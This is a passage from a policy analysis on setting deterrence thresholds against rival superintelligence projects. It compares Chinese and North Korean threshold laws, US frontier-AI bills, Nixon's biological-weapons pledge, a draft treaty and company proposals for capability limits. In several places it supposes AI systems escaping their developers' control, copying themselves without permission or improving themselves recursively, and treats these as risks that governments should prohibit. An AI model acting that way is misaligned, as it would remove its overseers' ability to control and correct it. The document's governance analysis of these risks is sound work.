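The United States also leads in AI development. If it declared that a bid for superintelligence justifies sabotage, the first projects to qualify might well be American, and China could cite the American doctrine when it acted against them. Steinberg and colleagues raised a related concern in 2002, that countries such as India and Russia would borrow the American argument to use against weaker neighbours.

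Their warning about hiding also applies to a published computing limit. A rival would learn from it which measurement to keep low, and could then make its work harder to watch by splitting it among smaller sites, as the UAE is planning to do because of Iran's drones.

A numerical limit on computing would also go out of date. Trump's memorandum requires agencies to review their guidance every year because AI changes so fast. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability each year, a capability that required the full limit at the start of a four-year strategy would require only one-sixteenth of it by the end. The drafters could lower the limit annually, but each revision would reopen the argument between agencies and could put a rival that had complied with the previous limit in breach without it having done anything new.

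## Thresholds written into law

One reason to write a deterrent threshold into law is that a law lasts until a legislature votes to change it, while a president can cancel a doctrine document with one signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI memorandum. China wrote a threshold for Taiwan into law in 2005, and North Korea wrote one for its nuclear weapons in 2022. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three substantial bills on advanced AI, but their thresholds apply to companies and contain no threat against China.

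### China's law on Taiwan

Article 8 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) requires the state to use "non-peaceful means and other necessary measures" if any of three things happens:

- "Taiwan independence" forces cause Taiwan's secession from China, under any name or by any means.
- Major incidents occur that would entail Taiwan's secession.
- The possibilities for peaceful reunification are completely exhausted.

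The Anti-Secession Law reiterated the core of Beijing's Taiwan policy and its red lines, according to CSIS, which published a translation. Putting that policy into a statute suited the problem as Beijing saw it. Wang Zhaoguo, a vice-chairman of the legislature's standing committee, told delegates on 8 March 2005 that Taiwan's leaders were trying to give secession a legal basis through a referendum or "constitutional reengineering", according to Xinhua's *Draft Anti-Secession Law explained* (2005). He also said that Chinese people at home and overseas had increasingly called for legal means to stop them.

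The delegates passed the law six days later by 2,896 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to AsiaNews' *Beijing launches anti-secession law against Taiwan* (2005). China's legislature doesn't defeat bills that the Communist Party leadership wants, so the vote is poor evidence of public opinion. But it showed foreign governments that the leadership was united and let later leaders present the threat as the nation's rather than their own.

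China's Anti-Secession Law has outlasted the presidency of Hu Jintao, who signed it. Beijing could in principle repeal it as quickly as it passed it, but any Chinese leader who proposed repeal would seem to be accepting Taiwan's independence.

Much of Article 8 is vague. Wang mentioned a referendum, but the law doesn't, so Taiwan's leaders cannot tell whether holding one would count as a major incident. "Non-peaceful means" could be a blockade or an invasion. The cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decide what to do and then promptly report to the legislature. Beijing could also declare the possibilities for peaceful reunification exhausted even if Taiwan had done nothing new, which weakens the link between punishment and conduct that Schelling thought a threat needed. In return, the law offers some assurance, including talks "on an equal footing"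 and a high degree of autonomy after reunification.

A vague trigger can cancel the credibility that a law adds to a threat. Suppose that a law makes doing nothing 8 units worse for the declaring state in the earlier example, compared with 5 for a less formal commitment. The state then responds at any cost below 20, and the chance of a response is 10/20, or 0.50. But if the leader can plausibly deny that the trigger has occurred, the 8 units no longer apply and the chance falls back to 0.10. If denial is plausible 40 per cent of the time, the overall chance is 0.34, and the rival's expected penalty of almost 14 still exceeds its gain of 10. If denial is plausible 80 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.18 and the expected penalty is about 7, so the rival crosses the threshold.

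### North Korea's law on nuclear use

North Korea's Supreme People's Assembly adopted its law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. It allows the country to use nuclear weapons in five situations:

- An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
- An enemy has attacked the country's leadership or nuclear command, with any kind of weapon, or is about to.
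- An enemy has launched a deadly attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
- Nuclear use is necessary to stop a war from spreading or dragging on, or to seize the initiative in it.
- Some other catastrophe threatens the state's existence and its people's safety, and only nuclear weapons can answer it.

A 2013 law presented the weapons mainly as a means of repelling and retaliating against an attack by a hostile nuclear power. The 2022 law openly allows North Korea to use them first, including against a conventional attack that it believes is coming. North Korea alone decides whether an attack is "imminent", and the last situation on the list could cover almost anything.

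Kim Jong Un told North Korea's assembly that the law made the country's nuclear status irreversible and that he would not bargain over it. A year later the assembly wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution. Kim could have both texts changed within days, so they hardly constrain him. But they help him in negotiations, because an American diplomat who asks for disarmament is now asking North Korea to break its own constitution.

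One clause, much firmer than the rest, requires North Korea's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the nuclear command system. Like the Norwegian directive of 1949, the clause is meant to keep the response from depending on who is in charge after the attack, so that killing Kim would not prevent it. It does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the launch.

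### Automatic sanctions for a nuclear test

The Chinese and North Korean laws threaten force over a political act or an attack. An American law of 1994 is a better match for an AI deterrence threshold because it punished weapons development. Senator John Glenn, who wrote it, wanted to leave the president very little discretion. The law required the United States to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that exploded a nuclear device.

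India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on both. The threat had been about as credible as a threat can be, but the penalty was too small to deter either country.

The law was also easier to soften than its wording suggested. Pakistan bought a lot of American wheat, and by mid-July Congress had exempted the export credits that paid for it. In October it let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year. An AI law with automatic sanctions on Chinese companies would face similar pressure from American firms that sell to them.

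### Three bills on frontier AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills before Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft the day before.

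All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | Power | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model; in the July version, an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce, with licensed private verifiers | July version: suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | July version: orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
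| MONITOR Act | A developer wants to release an advanced model | Commerce, with independent verifiers | Withhold approval | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | A model breaches federal safety standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary, with government evaluators inside the companies | Block release, halt models in an emergency, limit the growth of capabilities | Emergency powers almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

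The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan led with the Republican Jay Obernolte, gives the most exact definitions. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

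According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Fines for defying an order could reach $10 million a day.

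Trahan's revised bill drops the July version's override of stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach to model releases into a licensing system. As with the Anti-Secession Law, the legislature would be following a policy the executive had already adopted.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the limit that MAIM's supporters want. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), require companies to follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research.

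### Orders to companies and threats to rivals

If an American laboratory exceeded a limit set under one of these bills, officials could inspect it, fine the company and take it to court. They could do none of this to a laboratory in Beijing, and governments use deterrence on people they can't compel.

Whether a government can enforce a law through prosecution depends on its actual power over the people concerned, not on whether the law calls the matter domestic. China's Anti-Secession Law calls Taiwan an "internal affair", so on paper it is as domestic as the FRONTIER Act. But Chinese police can't arrest anyone in Taipei, and Article 8 therefore threatens force where an ordinary statute would provide for prosecution.

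The American bills could still affect some foreign developers. The July text of FRONTIER covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model, which would probably include a Chinese company with American customers. Ignoring an order for 90 days could cost the company up to $900 million, though the government might be able to collect only from assets in the United States. The bill would not cover a secret military project in China with no American customers, yet that is the kind of project that would most alarm Washington.

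The July text's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A superintelligence project run by the Pentagon might therefore avoid an emergency order that would stop the same work at a private company. Chinese officials would have good reason not to treat such a law as a full American pledge of restraint.

Under the July bill, officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, apparently to avoid burdening developers whose models were no longer unusual. As algorithms improved, equally capable models would need less computing and fall below the threshold. This is a drawback in a domestic safety law and would be a much worse one in a law meant to deter a rival.

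The SAFE bill would be a more convincing pledge if CAISI used its power under the bill to forbid fully automated research, because the United States would then have accepted a legal limit on its own companies before asking China for anything. However, the bill does not require CAISI to use the power this way, and a later director could relax the limit.

Other bills come closer to foreign policy. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI's director oversee assessments of both American and competitors' AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The contents page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* also lists a section on international coalitions to align AI standards. Such assessments could supply the evidence for a threshold, and a coalition could help enforce one, but neither provision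 commits the government to respond.

A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addresses superintelligence directly. It would have the Energy Department assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend how to oversee them, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns against building superintelligence.) The options include nationalisation. These measures are again domestic, since the US government cannot nationalise a Chinese company.

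### What the defence bills contain

The existing American rule closest to a limit on Chinese AI restricts investment. Since January 2025, Treasury regulations have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Congress gave the restrictions a firmer legal basis in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. That act also authorised sanctions on certain companies in China's defence and surveillance industries.

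The Treasury's rule names an AI activity, a country and a consequence. But it is directed at American investors and is meant to keep American money and expertise out of Chinese AI, not to persuade a Chinese laboratory to stop at 10²⁵ operations. The penalty is also light, since a company with enough Chinese money can train as large a model as it likes.

The same act requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including artificial general intelligence. Part of the committee's work is to study how adversaries might use such systems and develop ways to counter them. This focus is closer to a threshold on use than to a limit on development. The committee's report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. Congress usually passes the defence bill in December, so that deadline is too late to shape the fiscal 2027 bill. Any threshold that comes out of the committee's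 work is more likely to appear in the fiscal 2028 bill.

Negotiators dropped a stronger measure from the fiscal 2026 bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The measure, which was in the Senate's version, would have made chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Since Congress didn't insist on that requirement, it would probably be reluctant to threaten sabotage over the president's objections.

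### Could Congress speak first?

Ordinary legislation is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act went to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, so the sponsors of all three bills will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but Trump can veto what it passes.

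Even if SAFE became law as early as March 2027, most of its measures would not begin until September 2028. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has not waited for Congress and has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Foreign policy is harder still for legislators because the president conducts it. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel recorded as their birthplace on their passports, ruling that only the president can recognise foreign governments. Congress can write sanctions into law, but it can't negotiate with Xi Jinping and doesn't directly control the spies and hackers who would enforce a threat of sabotage.

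A non-binding statement avoids most of these problems. In September 2012, five days before Netanyahu drew his red line at the United Nations, the US Senate voted 90 to 1 for a resolution rejecting any policy of containing an Iran capable of making nuclear weapons. The resolution stated that it did not authorise force. Senators could sound firm on Iran without voting for a war, which probably explains much of why so many supported it.

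Congress could put a similar sentence about AI in its annual defence bill, which already contains hundreds of unrelated provisions. The section on human control of nuclear launches became law this way in 2024. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, opens with a "sense of Congress" that AI approaching human-level ability calls for a national testing programme. A senator who wanted a threshold could write: "It is the sense of Congress that the United States should prevent China from conducting fully automated AI research above X operations, by sanctions or other necessary means."

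That sentence would nearly pass the four-part test, but the word "should" makes it advice to the president. "It is the policy of the United States to prevent" would be stronger, especially if the president signed the bill without objecting, because then both branches would have endorsed it. Supporters of either version would give up little by backing it. A Chinese analyst would know that, and would want to find out whether the White House had asked for the sentence and whether Congress had funded anything to enforce it.

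China's legislature could act much faster than Congress once the leadership had decided. But Beijing had been threatening force over Taiwan for decades before it passed the Anti-Secession Law in 2005, and it had held workshops with jurists, provincial leaders and Taiwan specialists before the delegates saw the draft. It has no comparable settled policy on a rival's AI. A law committing China to the retaliation that Hu Xijin proposed would be easier to draft, but it would set no limit on what American laboratories could build.

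## From one state's restraint to a shared prohibition

A government can start with itself rather than its rival. It can promise not to cross a line, invite others to promise the same, and then try to turn the promises into a rule for everyone. The United States did this with biological weapons in 1969 and with anti-satellite missile tests in 2022. The first pledge led to a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. The second won wide support, but not from the three other countries that had carried out such tests.

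### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would get rid of its stocks and would limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did not make these commitments conditional on Soviet actions.

Nixon's officials had prepared the announcement carefully. Public Papers of the Presidents' *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) says that he ordered a review soon after taking office, the first in more than 15 years. Nixon's *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) adds that the National Security Council had met the week before and that he had just briefed congressional leaders. On the day of the announcement, the main departments received the National Security Council's *National Security Decision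 Memorandum 35* (1969), which abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare" and split the work into two programmes. Nixon could then give up biological weapons while keeping chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*.

Nixon gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Power (2003), in *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, called the announcement a sop to critics of the Vietnam War and wrote that Nixon privately saw little military use for the weapons. Germs act slowly and can drift back over the army that releases them, and the United States could answer an anthrax attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are also cheap, so a ban suited a country that could already afford more expensive weapons.

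According to a State Department history, Nixon's announcement was meant to make it easier for the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, and for countries to agree on a convention against biological weapons. Britain had already proposed such a convention. The Soviet Union at first insisted that it cover chemical weapons too, but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention was signed on 10 April 1972 (Nixon Library, 2023), less than two and a half years after Nixon's pledge. The Senate did not approve either treaty until December 1974, after Nixon had resigned.

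The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, so it sets a development threshold. But it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their weapons better.

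The pledge produced a treaty but did not reassure the rival that mattered most. The two sides had no good way to check on each other, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment. Data centres are hard to check for the same reason.

### The anti-satellite pledge

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up to their target. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Harris invited other countries to make the same commitment.

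The promise was narrow, since the United States could still build the missiles and fire them at an empty point in space. It already knew it could hit a satellite, because it had destroyed a failing one in 2008. Breaking the promise would be obvious, since several countries track debris by radar.

Canada joined in May 2022, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France. Then, on 7 December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the commitment. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India abstained.

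Russia, China and India, the only countries besides the United States that had ever destroyed a satellite with such a missile, did not vote in favour, although their restraint would have made the most difference. Russia and China complained that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves, and preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space. Nobody carried out a destructive test in the two years after Harris's speech, but this is only weak evidence that the pledge worked, because eleven years had passed without one between the American interception in 2008 and India's test in 2019.

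Timing also matters, because a country that has finished testing loses less from a ban than one that hasn't started. If the United States completed a round of fully automated AI research and then proposed that everyone forgo it, Beijing would probably see the proposal as an attempt to lock in the American lead, especially as Xi has called China's right to development a red line.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

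In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines for AI and on ways to apply and enforce them. They left the choice of lines to governments, but the organisers suggested several, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on systems that copy themselves without permission.

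With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement, and none appears to have adopted the call as its own policy. Two of the organisers, the French group CeSIA and The Future Society, have since backed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which more specifically urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, essentially another name for an intelligence recursion. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also called for red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026), but he doesn't speak for any government.

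Some national leaders have moved in this direction. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, joined by the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

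These leaders came closer than most to connecting a threshold with a response, but the response was a meeting. They didn't say which capabilities they meant or address a rival, so the appeal fails the four-part test. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) welcomed the appeal in *We must pressure AI companies* and asked governments to invest in technology for verifying what AI hardware is doing, so that the United States and China could make a deal later.

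### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted such a deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers can build it safely. David Abecassis is also among the critics who doubted that a threat of sabotage would work in time.

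The draft sets two limits on the computing operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, it prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the coalition must approve and monitor training.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and below the training compute of several existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

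A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Running at half their top speed for ordinary 16-bit training, 16 of these chips would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but would struggle to do anything the treaty prohibits outright.

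Computing limits alone would soon fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to achieve what now takes 10²⁴, without needing approval. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms too, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think monitoring this research might be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, while intelligence agencies would use data on power consumption and chip sales to find hidden data centres.

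If a country evaded these measures, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. It could then use "other means" to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. The drafters don't specify the means, but sabotage would clearly qualify, and a military strike might. At this point the shared prohibition becomes a threat again, with an escalation ladder much like MAIM's.

The coalition's threat would have some advantages over one that Washington made by itself. A member that complied could point to the inspectors' findings, which would give it some assurance of being left alone. Members would also have agreed on the limit beforehand, so they could not easily claim ignorance of it. But the coalition would also apply the treaty to countries that never joined, and for them it would only be a threat from the strongest powers.

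It is less clear who would enforce the treaty against its two leading members. If inspectors found a secret American project, China would have to choose between tolerating it and confronting a nuclear power, much as it would without a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might weigh the risk of a rival's hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also accept that the political will to adopt the agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

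### The companies' proposals

Two American companies have been discussing another kind of limit. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while AI continues to improve. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

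Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Constantin points out that they did not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that cheated. They were speaking for a company, which can restrain itself but can't commit the US government to anything.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, on (geometric) average, has a perplexity of 8. A better model might score 6, so a limit would set a minimum, such as "no model below 6 until we can monitor it reliably". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure in a November post that included the company's own scores, even though they would help competitors judge its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity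 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post.

A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing because it still applies when better algorithms let a laboratory reach the same perplexity with fewer operations. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, makes a similar point in a comment included in Mowshowitz's article.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity doesn't register this later stage of training, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

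In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of that gap from models anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best scores overall. If the most advanced models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a fixed limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Developers would probably also put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

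Perplexity would be even harder to use between governments. Outsiders can roughly estimate a data centre's computing power, but an inspector would need access to the raw model to measure its perplexity. Neither China nor the United States is likely to give the other's officials that access.

Anthropic has also restrained itself without waiting for an agreement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Competitors can't easily check whether a company has kept to a two-week wait inside its own laboratory, although they can see whether it releases a model late.

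The US government has so far encouraged promises like these more than it has made its own. On 29 September, President Trump published an accord in which six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). A later president could turn these commitments into a national pledge, but the government would have to promise that its own agencies would obey the same limits.

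### Where governments could agree

The United Nations has the widest membership. Its General Assembly can adopt a prohibition over the objections of the leading AI powers, as it did in 2025 with the resolution on nuclear command, but it can't make them obey. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Altman told the Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. President Trump had told the General Assembly that week that the United States "totally rejects" global control of the technology, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

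In the latest UN initiative, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a special summit in Barbados on 23 November to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the initiative. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that this makes the choice of successor very important.

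The G20 is smaller and includes the United States, China, Russia and India. Britain takes over its presidency after the Miami summit. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and always retain control over AI systems. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact's four guardrails would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

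Burnham warned about AI that builds itself without human control, naming the activity more clearly than most leaders have, but he announced no consequence for developing it. He has offered Britain as an "honest broker", a plan that Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described as putting him on a collision course with Trump. The G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could reduce the compact to generalities.

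The AI summits have become less useful for bringing those two governments together. Both signed a declaration on AI risk at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to define thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The United States refused to sign the main statement at Paris in February 2025, and by the New Delhi summit in February 2026 the emphasis had moved from safety to spreading AI's benefits.

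A smaller meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 returned to safety. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training, and the signatories agreed to work on testing and incident reporting. They set no limit on capabilities. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA complained the text was too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the US government did not, nor did the Chinese government or any Chinese company.

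### Would a leading state go first?

Whether going first is worth the risk for a state depends mainly on what it loses if its rival doesn't follow. Suppose a shared halt would be worth 20 units more to the leading state than both sides carrying on. If q is the chance that the rival follows and L is the leading state's loss if the rival doesn't, the pledge is worth making when 20q > L(1 − q).

| Pledge | Loss if the rival doesn't follow (L) | q must exceed |
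|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, with nuclear weapons in reserve | 2 | 0.09 |
| AI, permanent | 30 | 0.60 |
| AI, lapses if the rival continues, and the state always finds out | 10 | 0.33 |
| AI, lapses if the rival continues, but the state finds out only 40 per cent of the time | 22 | 0.52 |

Nixon could renounce biological weapons without much trust in Moscow. For AI, a conditional pledge ("for as long as China does the same") would help, but much of its value would depend on being able to detect a secret project.

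The case against an American pledge is strong because the United States has only a short lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. No president would lightly give up that lead for a pledge that other states might not match, and American companies would also lose business.

A president who came to believe that fully automated research might escape human control would no longer see forgoing it as much of a sacrifice, because winning the race could be as bad as losing it. This is the closest parallel to 1969, when Nixon gave up weapons he didn't think his own army could safely use. The president could also make the pledge quickly, since it would need no foreign government's consent, and it would make a later demand on China look less like an attempt to hold a competitor back.

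The pledge would be more convincing if outsiders could check it, for example by inspecting the largest American data centres. Nixon's officials destroyed stocks of weapons and still failed to persuade people like Alibek, so an American promise about software would need at least as much evidence.

China could go first instead. It did so in 1964, when it promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States has never made the same promise. As long as China is behind in AI, it would probably give up less than the United States by pledging not to fully automate its AI research, so Washington would take the pledge less seriously.
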